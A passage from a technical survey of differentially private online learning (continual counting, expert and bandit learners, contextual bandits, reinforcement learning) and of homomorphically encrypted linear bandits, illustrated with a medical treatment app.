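
L(Rx + z)

where z is Laplace noise. R determines which sums get noise, and L determines how to combine them into totals. If R only copies the outcomes, this is noise on every outcome. If R = A, it is noise on every total. In the tree, R has one row per node. The noise scale is the largest column sum of R (in absolute values) divided by ε, and the error grows with that scale and with the size of L's rows.

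The operator can also get the total after patient 7 by subtracting node 8 from node 1–8. Patient 8 hasn't arrived yet, but their outcome cancels, so the operator needs only the noise for those two nodes, which it can draw in advance. This uses two noise terms instead of three and cuts the standard deviation from 9.8 to 8.

Arkhipov and Kalinin (2026), in *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization*, found a small factorisation by numerical search and a rule for extending it to any length. The resulting method's largest expected squared error is about 0.078·log₂³(T)/ε², about 25 times smaller than the binary tree's 2·log₂³(T)/ε². By these leading terms alone, the standard deviation at 2²⁰ patients falls by a factor of 5, from about 126 to about 25. The method still needs memory of only order log T. Arkhipov and Kalinin left open whether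 any method could achieve error that grows more slowly than log³(T), and Harrison and Leeman have since proved that none can.

### Learners that see every option's reward

Suppose the app also predicts whether patients will turn up for their appointments, and it can choose between K prediction rules. Once it knows whether a patient turned up, the app can score all K rules, including the ones it did not use. Researchers call this full information, and they often call the rules experts. The standard analysis makes no assumption about the patients, so the errors can come in any order. Regret compares the learner with the single rule that turns out best over the whole run. Without privacy, the best possible regret is of order √(T·log K).

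Such a learner needs only K running totals of errors, so the operator can use a tree for each rule. According to Bairaktari and colleagues, Jain, Kothari and Thakurta (2011), in *Differentially Private Online Learning*, were the first to do this, with a learner that follows whichever option has the best noisy record. They covered a broad class of problems with convex costs, and for quadratic costs their regret grew only as (ln T)^1.5. Smith and Thakurta sharpened the guarantees in 2013. Then Agarwal and Singh (2017), in *The Price of Differential Privacy For Online Learning*, proved that privacy adds a term that barely grows with T. For K rules, their regret is of order

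√(T·log K) + K·log K·log²T / ε

The second term is small because the noise adds to the learner's loss about once, not in every round. If the noise on the totals has the same distribution in every round, the learner's choices are the same on average as if the operator had drawn one set of noise at the start and kept it. A single draw that makes a rule look 100 errors better than it is can mislead the learner into making about 100 extra errors, however long the run.

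Although the privacy term barely grows, it can stay larger than the learning term for many rounds. Ignoring constants, with 10 rules and ε = 1, the learning term is about 1,500 and the privacy term about 4,400 after a million rounds. After 100 million rounds, they are about 15,200 and 7,800.

The factor K in the second term is also a problem when there are many rules, because one patient can change all K totals. With 100,000 rules and a million rounds, the term exceeds the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing. For this case, *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) gives a bound of order √(T·log K) + T^(1/3)·log K/ε^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor in T and δ. K appears only inside logarithms in this bound.

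Learners with this kind of bound limit their privacy loss by rarely switching rules. They start from a standard method that picks each rule with probability proportional to e^(−η·errors), where η is a learning rate. One patient changes a rule's errors by at most 1, so each draw has a privacy loss of at most 2η. These losses add up over draws, but the probabilities change little from one patient to the next, so the learner can usually keep its current rule instead of drawing a new one for each of a million patients.

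In Li and Ye's *Private Online Prediction from Experts with Small Losses* (2026), the learner keeps a rule at least until its recent errors pass a noisy threshold. It then decides at random whether to draw again, with a probability that depends on those errors. A good rule makes few errors, so a learner that has found one rarely draws again. The regret is of order √L⋆ up to logarithmic factors, where L⋆ is the number of errors the best rule makes. If the best rule is wrong about 100 patients in a million, √L⋆ is 10, while √T is 1,000.

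These results assume that the learner's choices do not influence later outcomes. An app that sends reminders to the patients it expects to miss their appointments violates that assumption. Li and Ye proved that when outcomes can depend on the learner's earlier choices and there are at least 2T rules to choose from, regret of order √T/(ε·log T) is unavoidable, even if some rule never errs.

In the opposite case, every rule has a fixed error rate, and regret need not grow with T. *Optimal Gap-Dependent Regret for Private Stochastic Decision-Theoretic Online Learning* (2026) solved a published open problem by establishing the best possible regret rate under pure DP. One term in the rate, log K/Δ, comes from having to tell the best rule from its closest rival, where Δ is the difference between their error rates. The other, log K/ε, comes from privacy.

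### Bandits with fixed success rates

The treatment app gets less information because it has no data on what the other drug would have done. We first consider the case where each treatment has a fixed success rate.

Mishra and Thakurta's 2015 algorithm was the first private learner with regret logarithmic in T. It kept a tree for each action and used the noisy average in an upper confidence bound. Azize and colleagues put the regret added by privacy at order K·log^2.5(T)/ε, a factor of log^1.5(T) more than necessary. A tree provides a new total after every patient, but a bandit doesn't need most of these totals.

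Hu, Huang and Mehta (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Private Online Learning in a Stochastic Environment*, updated much less often. Their learner collects outcomes for each action in batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. When a batch is full, it adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε once to the batch's sum, works out the average, and discards everything older. Each patient is in exactly one batch, so parallel composition keeps the total privacy loss at ε. For an action whose latest full batch has n patients, the score at round t is

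noisy average + √(3·ln t / n) + 3·ln t / (ε·n)

The second term covers bad luck in the outcomes and the third covers the Laplace noise.

The regret follows from asking when these bonuses become smaller than Δ, the action's shortfall from the best, because at that point the learner stops choosing the action. The second term gets there when n is of order log(T)/Δ², and the third when n is of order log(T)/(εΔ). Each patient on the worse action costs Δ recoveries. Multiplying by Δ and adding up over the actions gives regret of order

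Σ log(T)/Δ + K·log(T)/ε

where the sum runs over all actions except the best. A different learner, by Sajed and Sheffet in 2019, had already reached this bound, but it needed to know T in advance.

For a given action, the privacy term is larger than the ordinary one only when ε is below Δ. If drug A helps 70% of patients and drug B helps 50%, then Δ = 0.2. Ignoring constants, the ordinary term is 5·ln T, and the privacy term is ln T at ε = 1 and 10·ln T at ε = 0.1. The privacy term is therefore largest relative to the ordinary one when the drugs are easy to tell apart. A learner that could have rejected a terrible drug after a few patients has to try it on more of them until the difference is clear despite the noise. If two drugs are nearly equal, the learner needs thousands of patients anyway, and noise of size 1/ε is small by comparison.

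Shariff and Sheffet proved in 2018 that no private learner can avoid the term K·log(T)/ε. Azize and colleagues' version of the argument compares the real world with a second one in which B is slightly better than A. In the second world a good learner gives B to nearly everybody, so the chance that only n patients get it is roughly 1/T. The two worlds differ in the outcomes of only about Δn of those n patients. By group privacy, the chance of stopping at n patients in the real world is at most about e^(εΔn)/T, which stays tiny until n reaches ln(T)/(εΔ). With ε = 0.1, Δ = 0.2 and a million patients, the learner must give B to roughly 690 people, and about 138 of them fail to recover when they would have recovered on A.

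This matched the upper bound in order, but constants matter when each unit is a patient. Azize and colleagues worked out the exact constant for rewards of 0 or 1. In the long run, they proved, regret is at least

log(T) · Σ Δₐ / d(μₐ, μ⋆), with d(μₐ, μ⋆) = min over z of [ ε·(z − μₐ) + kl(z, μ⋆) ]

Here μₐ is the action's success rate, μ⋆ is the best success rate, and kl(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)) measures how easy it is to tell a rate of p from a rate of q. The proof uses a hypothetical success rate z between μₐ and μ⋆. It accounts for the gap between μₐ and z by changing patients' outcomes, with each change adding ε, and for the gap between z and μ⋆ by chance. The bound uses the z that makes the total of the two parts smallest.

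When ε is large enough, changing outcomes gives no advantage, and the bound is the same as without privacy. For success rates of 70% and 50%, this holds from ε = 0.85 upward, so privacy does not increase the leading term in that range. For a million patients, the leading term is about 32 lost recoveries at ε = 0.85 or more, 77 at 0.2, 146 at 0.1 and about 1,390 at 0.01.

Azize and colleagues also built two learners whose regret matches this bound up to a factor that can be set arbitrarily close to 1. Both keep all past rewards, which refutes a conjecture by Hu and colleagues that every optimal private learner must discard them, as theirs does. Hu and colleagues had reasoned that a sum over all batches contains the noise of every batch. But the number of noise terms grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, and for errors large enough to mislead a learner, the sum of several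 Laplace noise terms is hardly worse than a single one.

Suppose an action is tried on 1,023 patients, in batches of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and succeeds half the time. A learner that forgets earlier batches estimates the success rate from the last 512 patients, with one noise term. A learner that remembers them uses all 1,023 patients, with ten noise terms. At ε = 1, the standard deviation of the error is about 0.022 for forgetting and 0.016 for remembering. At ε = 0.1, forgetting does better for a group this small, with 0.035 against 0.046. The proof concerns long runs, but the new learners also had lower regret in simulations of a million rounds.

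### Bandits in a changing world

Success rates can change over time, for example because a virus mutates or because the patients who sign up in winter differ from those who sign up in summer. In an adversarial bandit, the rewards can follow any sequence, and regret is the difference between the learner's total reward and that of the single action that was best over the whole run. The best possible regret without privacy is of order √(KT).

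Privacy is harder to add in adversarial bandits. EXP3, the classic learner, divides each observed loss by the probability of the action that produced it, which greatly magnifies losses from rarely chosen actions. *Faster Rates for Private Adversarial Bandits* (Asi, Raman and Talwar, 2025) gives examples in which EXP3's privacy loss in a single round grows with T. In 2013, Smith and Thakurta gave a private learner with regret of order K·T^(3/4)/ε. In 2017, Agarwal and Singh, and separately Tossou and Dimitrakakis, improved this to √(KT·log K)/ε by adding noise to every loss.

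Asi and colleagues replaced the 1/ε with 1/√ε, using a conversion that works on any bandit learner able to cope with noisy and sometimes negative losses:

1. Group the rounds into batches of 1/ε patients and give everyone in a batch the same treatment.
2. Average the batch's losses. One patient can change this average by at most ε.
3. Add Laplace noise of scale 1 to the average and pass it to the ordinary learner as if it were one round.

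The noise is now about as large as a single loss, whatever the value of ε. The ordinary learner plays εT rounds, so its regret over those rounds is of order √(K·εT). Each round covers 1/ε patients, so the total regret is of order √(KT/ε), plus a term of order 1/ε from the batching.

With two treatments, a million patients and ε = 0.01, each batch has 100 patients. Ignoring constants, the new bound is about 14,100 lost recoveries, compared with about 118,000 for the 2017 bound and about 1,400 for the bound without privacy.

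This improvement gave the first proof that central DP beats local DP for adversarial bandits. When every patient's phone adds its own noise of scale 1/ε, the noise in a total over T patients is about √(2T)/ε. Once ε falls below 1/√T, this noise exceeds T, the largest possible difference between two treatments, so the learner can't reliably tell which treatment is better. Asi and colleagues cite a proof that every locally private learner then has regret linear in T. For a million patients, the threshold is ε = 0.001. Their own learner, which relies on a trusted operator, still has sublinear regret below this threshold, as long as ε shrinks more slowly than 1/T.

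The regret guarantee assumes that the losses do not depend on the learner's earlier choices, though the privacy guarantee holds either way. If the losses can depend on those choices, no learner with central DP can achieve sublinear regret once ε is much smaller than 1/√T, so the advantage over local DP disappears.

When success rates are fixed, Hu and colleagues give a bound of √(KT·log T) + K·log(T)/ε that holds whatever the gaps between the actions. Privacy adds the second term, which matters less as T grows. In the bound √(KT/ε), privacy instead multiplies the whole expression by 1/√ε. Asi and colleagues could not remove this factor, and they showed why a large family of learners, including EXP3 and its batched versions, cannot avoid it.

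The argument uses two treatments, where A always has a loss of ½ and B always has a loss of 1. A learner with regret R can give B to only about R patients in total, or one in every T/R. Suppose B's loss then drops to 0. Under ε-DP, the learner needs about 1/ε patients on B before its behaviour can change much. At one in every T/R patients, that takes T/(Rε) rounds, and the learner loses ½ in each. So R must be at least of order T/(Rε), and therefore at least of order √(T/ε).

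The proof covers only learners that quickly cut back on a bad action and then keep trying it at a low, steady rate. Some other design might still have an additive privacy cost. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (late 2026) still cited √(KT/ε) as the rate for central DP.

Asi and colleagues also studied learners that choose among N advisers instead of K treatments. An adviser could be a clinical guideline that recommends A or B based on a patient's features. The first learner treats each guideline as an action and has regret of order √(NT/ε), which is good for a handful of guidelines. The second is for many guidelines and has regret of order √(KT·log N)·log(KT)/ε. The third is for many guidelines and a very small ε. The first learner protects both the patients' outcomes and the recommendations, while the other two protect only the outcomes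 and treat the recommendations as public.

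## Proofs on the cost of differential privacy: learners that use personal features

A learner that uses each patient's context makes better recommendations than a simple bandit, but it has more information to protect. The context is sensitive, the recommendation can reveal something about it, and the learner stores a matrix of statistics instead of a few totals.

### Why ordinary DP rules out personal recommendations

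In the diabetes example, a learner with ε = 1 had to give 27% of patients the wrong treatment, because ordinary DP limits how far a recommendation can depend on the patient's own diabetes status. The argument works for every ε and δ. Let p be the probability that a patient without diabetes gets B, the worse treatment for them, and let q be the probability that a patient with diabetes gets A, which is worse for them. The two patients differ in one entry of the data, so the DP inequality applies in both directions:

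1 − p ≤ e^ε·q + δ  and  1 − q ≤ e^ε·p + δ

Adding these and rearranging gives

p + q ≥ 2(1 − δ) / (1 + e^ε)

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of patients, so more data can't reduce the error rates below this bound. If the two groups are equally large and each error lowers the expected number of recoveries by Δ, the regret over T patients is at least Δ·T·(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε), which grows linearly in T.

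Shariff and Sheffet state the result for ε < ln 2 and δ < 0.25. Within those limits, the formula implies that more than a quarter of patients get the wrong treatment. At ε = 5 and δ = 0, the minimum share falls to 0.7%, or about 6,700 patients in a million, but ε = 5 gives little protection.

Joint DP avoids this obstacle because its guarantee doesn't cover the patient's own recommendation, so p and q can both fall to zero. Patient 101's data affect later patients' recommendations only through the stored statistics, so Shariff and Sheffet need ordinary DP only for the sequence of noisy V's and u's.

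### Noise on the matrix

Mishra and Thakurta had already proposed a similar learner in 2015, but without a regret proof and without a step to keep the noisy V usable. Shariff and Sheffet supplied both. Their learner works as follows:

1. It appends the reward r to the feature vector x, which gives a row of d + 1 numbers. Multiplying this row by itself gives a matrix that contains both x xᵀ and x r, so one running total holds V and u.
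2. It releases this total through the tree mechanism, with Gaussian noise on every entry of each node.
3. It adds a large multiple of the identity matrix I to the noisy V.
4. It chooses by an upper confidence bound, as before, but with a larger β.

The third step is necessary because noise can make V unusable. Suppose 200 patients have taken B, 10 of them with diabetes, and the noise turns the count of 10 into −2. Even if the other entries of V are exact, the number under the square root in the bonus for the next patient with diabetes is about −0.36, so the learner cannot compute the bonus.

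To prevent this, Shariff and Sheffet work out a size Υ that the noise will very probably not exceed in any round, and they add 2Υ·I. Together, the noise and the shift act like a λ between Υ and 3Υ. They also analyse Wishart noise, a random matrix that never has this problem but is so large that they subtract a multiple of I to improve the bound.

The regret follows in three steps. Leaving out logarithms, Υ is of order √d/ε, since the tree adds only logarithmic factors. A large λ pulls the estimate θ̂ towards zero, and β must grow by about √λ, or d^(1/4)/√ε, to allow for it. In each round the learner loses at most 2β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x), and the squares of these roots add up to only about d·log T, because every patient in a poorly explored direction enlarges V there. The total loss is therefore of order β·√(dT), which gives

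d·√T + d^(3/4)·√(T/ε)

The first term is the regret without privacy. With 4 features, a million patients and ε = 0.1, the two terms are 4,000 and about 8,900, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the best treatment beats the others by at least Δ for every patient, both terms grow only as powers of log T, and the privacy term becomes d^(3/2)/(εΔ), again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The constants are very large. For the diabetes example with a million patients, ε = 1, δ of one in a million and 99% confidence, Υ is about 250,000. The learner behaves as if λ were at least that large, compared with 1 in the earlier example, and the proven limit on regret is more than 5 million lost recoveries. The proof establishes how fast regret grows, but the limit is too large to guarantee anything for an app of this size.

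### Local DP: from T^(3/4) to √T

Patients who don't trust the operator can have their phones add noise to x xᵀ and x r before sending them. Because each report has its own noise, the noise in the totals grows as √T. An effective λ of order √T makes β grow as T^(1/4), so the regret, which grows as β√T, is of order T^(3/4). Zheng and colleagues proved a regret bound of order T^(3/4)/ε in 2020 and suggested that regret of order √T might be impossible.

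A year later, Han and colleagues reached √T/ε by assuming that the contexts are well spread out in every direction, so that no kind of patient is rare. *On the Optimal Regret of Locally Private Linear Contextual Bandit* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2024) showed why rare patients make the problem so hard and how to remove the assumption.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a rare condition. If each phone adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to its report, the noise in the count has a standard deviation of about 141. The operator can't reliably tell that these patients exist, let alone which treatment suits them. In general, local noise at a fixed ε hides any group of about √n among n patients.

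Standard regret proofs use the square root of the average squared prediction error as the loss per patient, which leads to regret of order T^(3/4). Li and colleagues proved that no locally private estimate can avoid a squared error large enough to lead to this bound on every distribution of contexts. But the square root can overstate the loss. If the prediction is off by 1 for 1 patient in 100 and exact for the rest, the average squared error is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1, while the average loss is at most 0.01. If error is measured by its average absolute value instead, the same failure is consistent with regret of order √T.

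They also showed that the usual method of adding noise to each patient's raw data can't achieve regret below T^(2/3), even with a better analysis. Their learner instead adapts its requests to the phones, sorting contexts into layers as it learns which directions are common. Its regret is of order √T when contexts are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

*Beyond Covariance Matrix* (2025) gives the logarithmic factor hidden in that bound as log^d(T). With 4 features and a million patients, the factor is about 36,000, which makes the bound far larger than the number of patients.

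*Decision Making in Changing Environments* (2025) reduced the regret's dependence on d to a power, giving a bound of order d^(3/2)·√T/ε. It also proved a lower bound of order d·√T/ε, so the regret can improve by at most a factor of √d. In every round, its learner solves an optimisation problem that takes exponential time. The method in *Beyond Covariance Matrix* runs efficiently, but its regret bound is of order d^(5/2)·√T/ε. With 100 features, the factor multiplying √T/ε is 100 in the lower bound, 1,000 for the exponential-time learner and 100,000 for the efficient one.

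The cost of privacy is almost completely known when there are finitely many possible contexts, which can arrive in any order. *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* (Richard, 2026) analyses a learner that sends each phone a list with one treatment for every context. The phone picks the treatment for its patient's context. It then writes down S zeros, one for each possible context, and changes the zero for the patient's context to a 1 if the patient recovered. Before reporting these entries, it randomises them. A true 1 stays a 1 with probability ½, and every 0 becomes a 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), which is 27% at ε = 1. With 100 contexts, a report at that ε contains about 27 ones, at most one of which records an actual recovery. The phone does not need to report the treatment, because the operator knows which one the list gave for each context.

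For small ε, the regret is of order S·√(KT)/ε, where S is the number of contexts, K the number of treatments and T the number of patients. Without privacy it is of order √(SKT), so local DP multiplies the regret by a factor of order √S/ε. The √S arises because the operator can't tell which context a reward came from. Richard proved a matching lower bound, up to constants and a factor of √log K. With 100 contexts, 2 treatments, a million patients and ε = 1, the formula for general ε gives a regret of about 159,000, compared with 14,100 without privacy.

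### Joint DP at almost no cost

Measuring absolute error instead of squared error also helps when patients trust the operator. *Beyond Covariance Matrix* describes a learner with joint DP whose regret is of order √T + 1/ε if contexts come from a fixed distribution.

The learner privately estimates a matrix U that stretches rarer feature directions more. It scales every patient's contribution to the same length before adding noise. The width of a patient's confidence bound is proportional to the length of Ux, where x is the patient's feature vector. A group that makes up 1% of patients gets a bound about 100 times as wide as a group that includes everyone, but this affects only 1% of recommendations, so the average width stays small.

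The learner works in periods that double in length. It fits its model once per period, on that period's patients only, and drops any treatment whose upper bound for the current patient is below another treatment's lower bound. After a period of n patients, the average error is of order √(d/n) + d/(εn). Summed over all patients, the first term grows as √T, while the second shrinks faster with n and so its sum grows only logarithmically.

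For a small, fixed number of treatments, the regret is of order √(dT) + d^(3/2)/ε. With 4 features, a million patients and ε = 0.1, the first term is 2,000 and the privacy term is 80, compared with a privacy term of about 8,900 for Shariff and Sheffet's learner. The two privacy terms are not fully comparable, because the older learner's guarantee covers contexts that arrive in any order. If the app's patients change with the seasons, or an advertisement suddenly attracts a new group, only the older guarantee applies.

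Attias and colleagues also assume a fixed distribution, but they don't need a linear model. Their learner chooses from N candidate predictors, one of which must be correct, and it also uses periods of doubling length. Each patient's data enter a single private fit, so the privacy loss of the whole run is the loss of one fit. The operator can publish every fitted predictor, and each phone can apply it to its own patient's context, which gives joint DP with δ = 0. The regret is of order √(KT·log N)·(1 + 1/√ε). Privacy therefore multiplies the main term, by about 4 at ε = 0.1, while in the linear case it only adds a small term.

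### Shuffle DP

*Privacy Amplification via Shuffling for Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) notes that joint DP multiplies regret by a factor, while local DP raises it much more, and studies shuffling as a compromise. With a shuffler, phones can add much less noise than under local DP, but the operator has to wait for a batch of reports.

The batch size B involves a trade-off. The learner adds roughly as much noise to each batch as a trusted operator would, so the noise in the running total grows with the square root of the number of batches, √(T/B). By the same reasoning as for local DP, this noise makes the regret about √T·(T/B)^(1/4). The learner also uses an old estimate within each batch, which can add roughly another B to the regret. With B = 1, the noise term is T^(3/4), the local rate. The two terms are equal at B = T^(3/5), which makes the regret T^(3/5) as well. For a million patients,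 that means about 250 batches of 4,000.

This is Chowdhury and Zhou's rate. Sarmasarkar (2026), in *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, gives it as T^(3/5)/√ε for contexts in any order and improves it to √(T/ε) for contexts from a fixed distribution.

The improvement comes from using very few batches, with lengths planned in advance, so there is little noise to add up. If a million patients come in four batches, the second batch has about 2,700 patients, the third about 139,000 and the fourth nearly everyone else. A short first batch provides a rough estimate. During each later batch, the learner tries only the treatments it has not yet ruled out for the patient and spreads its choices so that the data cover all directions. The main terms of the bound are d^(3/2)·√T + d^(5/4)·√(T/ε).

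### Success rates that follow a curve

A linear model can predict a success rate above 100%. Generalised linear models avoid this by passing θ·x through a fixed curve, such as the S-shaped logistic curve, that stays between 0 and 1. Sarmasarkar's results cover these models, and for joint DP they allow contexts in any order.

Such models are harder to make private because they have no formula like θ̂ = V⁻¹u. The learner must fit θ by an iterative search through the patients' records, and each search adds to the privacy loss, so the learner has to refit rarely. Under the standard rule, from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, the learner refits when the determinant of V has grown by a set factor. Noise can make the determinant fall, so the rule's proof no longer holds. Sarmasarkar has the learner refit only when the noisy matrix has more than doubled in some direction since the last fit, and proves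 that this still needs only about d·log T refits.

The learner also gives some patients the treatment it knows least about. The timing of these choices depends on other patients' data, so it could reveal something about them. Sarmasarkar proved that the timing also satisfies DP, because it depends on other patients only through noisy matrices. The regret is of order d·√T + d·√(T/ε). The privacy term, d·√(T/ε), is d^(1/4) times as large as Shariff and Sheffet's for linear rewards.

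Sarmasarkar's claim that these are the first algorithms for generalised linear bandits under shuffle or joint DP is too strong for joint DP, because *Beyond Covariance Matrix* had already covered such models for contexts from a fixed distribution, with regret of order √T + 1/ε. The new parts are the shuffle result, the joint DP result for contexts in any order, and a main regret term that does not become very large when the curve is nearly flat. In a logistic model, the factor that measures this flatness can grow exponentially with the size of the weights.

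The paper also proves that any learner with central DP loses at least about d/ε recoveries on some problem once T is at least of order d/ε², even if everybody's context is public and only the rewards need protection. This lower bound also holds for shuffle and joint DP, which protect more. Together with the known lower bound without privacy, it implies that the regret must be at least of order d·√T + d/ε.

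This lower bound is far below the privacy term in Sarmasarkar's upper bound for joint DP. With 4 features, a million patients and ε = 0.1, d/ε is 40, while the privacy term is about 12,600. Whenever T is at least d/ε², d/ε is also smaller than d·√T, so the lower bound does not rule out privacy that adds relatively little regret, even when contexts arrive in any order.

The table shows the best bounds described here, leaving out constants, logarithms, the number of treatments and the powers of d. The third column gives each bound's value for a million patients at ε = 0.1.

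| Privacy and contexts | Regret bound | Value | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint DP, fixed distribution (*Beyond Covariance Matrix*) | √T + 1/ε | 1,010 | √T + 1/ε |
| Joint DP, any order (Shariff and Sheffet) | √T + √(T/ε) | 4,160 | √T + 1/ε |
| Shuffle DP, fixed distribution (Sarmasarkar) | √T + √(T/ε) | 4,160 | √T + 1/ε |
| Shuffle DP, any order (Chowdhury and Zhou) | T^(3/5)/√ε | 12,600 | √T + 1/ε |
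| Local DP, fixed distribution (*Decision Making in Changing Environments*) | √T/ε | 10,000 | √T/ε |

### When treatments change the next state

So far, each patient has received one treatment. In reinforcement learning, each patient makes H visits, and the treatment at one visit affects the patient's condition, called the state, at the next. A treatment that helps today may be a bad choice because of the state it leads to.

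When each patient has several visits, one patient's data become much larger. *Differential privacy for bandits and RL* explains that they include how the patient would respond to every possible sequence of treatments. With two treatments and five visits, there are 32 such sequences. Ordinary DP still forces linear regret, since the one-visit case is a contextual bandit, so researchers use joint DP, which leaves all of the patient's own treatments out of the privacy guarantee.

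For a small number of states, Vietri and colleagues (2020), Chowdhury and Zhou, and Qiao and Wang (2023) proved successively sharper bounds under joint DP. The bounds are weaker with many states, where the learner has to generalise between them. In *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, He and Zhou (2026) studied a learner that scores a set of candidate functions, each of which predicts the total future reward from any state and treatment. The learner picks a function at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with the score, and uses it to choose treatments for a whole batch of patients.

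Each update reuses all past data, so the privacy losses add up over the updates. Larger batches mean fewer updates but more patients treated on old information. The shuffle model has the same trade-off and the same exponent, with regret over T patients of order T^(3/5)/ε^(2/5) plus the usual √T term.

Whether √T regret is possible depends on the model. In linear mixture models, the chances of moving between states are a weighted mix of known patterns. The learner needs only running totals, which the tree mechanism can supply, and Zhou proved regret of order √T in 2022. In linear MDPs, a different linear model, the best bound for learners that estimate future rewards directly is T^(3/5), from Luyo and colleagues. Ngo and colleagues in 2022 and Sahu in 2025 claimed √T for linear MDPs, but He and Zhou found errors in both proofs. Each applies the determinant rule, which keeps refits rare, to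 a noisy matrix. The rule fails there for the same reason that led Sarmasarkar to replace it.

Under local DP, each phone follows the policy it received for all H visits and then sends one randomised message. For small ε, Richard's learner has regret of order H²S²·√(KT)/ε, where S is now the number of states, and the lower bound is of order H·S·√(KT)/ε. With 10 states and 5 visits, these differ by a factor of 50. Without privacy, learning over several visits is essentially as hard as learning over one, apart from a factor of H for the larger total reward. Richard left open whether this is also true under local DP.

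## Proofs for a learner that computes on encrypted data

Differential privacy makes the learner's statistics less accurate. Homomorphic encryption keeps them accurate but lets the operator only add and multiply them. A linear learner also has to invert a matrix, take square roots and pick the highest score. In HELBA (Homomorphically Encrypted Linear Bandits), Garcelon and colleagues replaced each of these operations with a series of additions and multiplications and proved that the regret stays of the same order as without encryption. Earlier encrypted bandit algorithms encrypted only the rewards, used no contexts and relied on a trusted party to decrypt data.

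### One patient under encryption

In the basic version, a trusted third party sends the same public key and secret key to every patient's phone. Each patient's round then goes as follows:

1. The phone computes a feature vector for each treatment, encrypts them all and sends them to the operator.
2. The operator computes an encrypted score for each treatment, and from the scores an encrypted list with one number per treatment.
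3. The phone decrypts the list and recommends a treatment whose number is above a small threshold.
4. Once the patient reports the outcome, the phone encrypts the reward and the feature vector of the chosen treatment and sends both.
5. The operator adds them to its encrypted V and u.
6. The operator sends the phone one more encrypted number, and the phone's answer tells the operator whether to compute a new estimate.

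In step 4 the phone has to encrypt the feature vector afresh. If it sent a copy of the ciphertext from step 1, the operator could see which treatment the copy belonged to.

With fresh encryption, the operator never learns which treatment the patient got if the patient buys the medicine elsewhere. An app that ships the medicine itself learns the action anyway, and so does a web shop that has to display the product it recommends.

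Without decrypting anything, the operator knows the number of patients so far, the number of treatments, the constant λ, the confidence multiplier β and a limit L on the length of any feature vector. It uses these to bring encrypted values into the range that the next calculation requires.

### Dividing without division

Additions and multiplications produce only polynomials, and 1/x, √x and max(a, b) are not polynomials. The operator can't read a result to check whether it is accurate enough, so it has to fix the number of steps in advance, for the worst case.

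Some schemes avoid part of this problem by encrypting every bit of a number separately, which makes it easy to compare two numbers. However, Cheon, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Numerical Method for Comparison on Homomorphically Encrypted Numbers* that this makes addition and multiplication very inefficient. HELBA does a lot of matrix arithmetic, so it encrypts each number as a whole and approximates operations such as comparison.

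For the inverse of V, the operator starts with X = 1/c and M = V/c, where c is a number at least as large as V, and repeats

X' = X(2 − M)  and  M' = (2 − M)M

If V = 4 and c = 5, the correct answer is 0.25. The successive values of X are 0.2, 0.24, 0.2496 and 0.24999936, and those of M are 0.8, 0.96, 0.9984 and 0.99999744. M always equals V·X, so X approaches 1/V as M approaches 1. Each step squares the distance between M and 1, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles each time.

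The same formulas work for a matrix if the identity matrix I replaces 1, so 2 becomes 2I. Each eigenvalue of V (its size in one of d independent directions) then behaves like the single number in the example. The constant c must be at least the sum of the eigenvalues. The operator can't read them, but their sum after t patients is at most λd + L²t, so the operator sets c to that bound.

Such a cautious c requires extra steps. Where V is small compared with c, M starts close to 0, and at first each step only doubles it. The fast phase begins after about log₂(c/λ) steps. In Garcelon and colleagues' experiment, where patients had two features, λ was 1 and L was 5.5, the error bound requires 16 steps after 130 patients and 30 after a million. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, but every step adds to the multiplicative depth.

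The operator multiplies the approximate inverse by u to get the encrypted estimate. Garcelon and colleagues choose the precision so that this estimate is within 1/√t of the exact one, measured in the same units as the confidence bound. They add 1/√t to β to cover the difference.

### Square roots

The uncertainty bonus needs √z, where z = xᵀV⁻¹x. The method comes from the 2019 comparison paper, which needed roots because the larger of two numbers depends on |a − b|, which equals √((a − b)²). It starts with q = z and v = z − 1 and repeats

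q' = q(1 − v/2)  and  v' = v²(v − 3)/4

For z = 0.25, q takes the values 0.25, 0.344, 0.434, 0.488, 0.4995 and 0.4999994, approaching the correct root, 0.5. At every step q² = z(1 + v), so q approaches √z as v shrinks to 0.

The method requires z to be between 0 and 1, so the operator divides z by a known upper limit and corrects for this afterwards. Very small values of z take many steps, as small values of M did. HELBA therefore adds a small constant to z to keep it away from 0 and to cover the error in the approximate inverse. After taking the root, it adds another 1/t to cover the error in the root.

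All these corrections raise the score because the regret proof requires each treatment's score to be at least its true expected reward, with high probability. A score that is slightly too high may lead the learner to try a treatment a little more often than necessary, but if the best treatment's score were too low, the learner could stop choosing it.

### Finding the highest score

To compare two encrypted scores a and b between 0 and 1, the operator starts with x = a − b and repeats

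x' = x(3 − x²)/2

This pushes any positive x towards 1 and any negative x towards −1. For scores a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, x goes through 0.1, 0.150, 0.223, 0.328, 0.475, 0.659, 0.845, 0.966 and 0.998, and the ninth step gives 0.999996. (x + 1)/2 is then almost exactly 1, which means a is larger. If b were larger, it would be almost exactly 0.

This takes longer when the scores are closer, because a small x grows by a factor of only about 1.5 per step. A difference of 0.001 needs about 11 more steps than a difference of 0.1.

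The polynomial comes from *Efficient Homomorphic Comparison Methods with Optimal Complexity*, by Cheon, Kim and Kim. If a single polynomial is fitted directly to the comparison, the number of multiplications it needs grows exponentially with the number of accurate bits. Applying a simple polynomial repeatedly takes far fewer. Nine repetitions of the cubic above amount to a polynomial of degree 19,683, but need only 18 multiplications in a chain. The 2019 method also used repetition, but it needed a division in every step, and comparing 16-bit integers took more than 20 minutes. The new method was 18 times faster, averaging 1.22 milliseconds per pair when each ciphertext held many pairs. A learner that serves one patient at a time has only a few scores to compare, so it can't spread the computing time over many pairs.

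The comparison also gives the larger of two numbers, since

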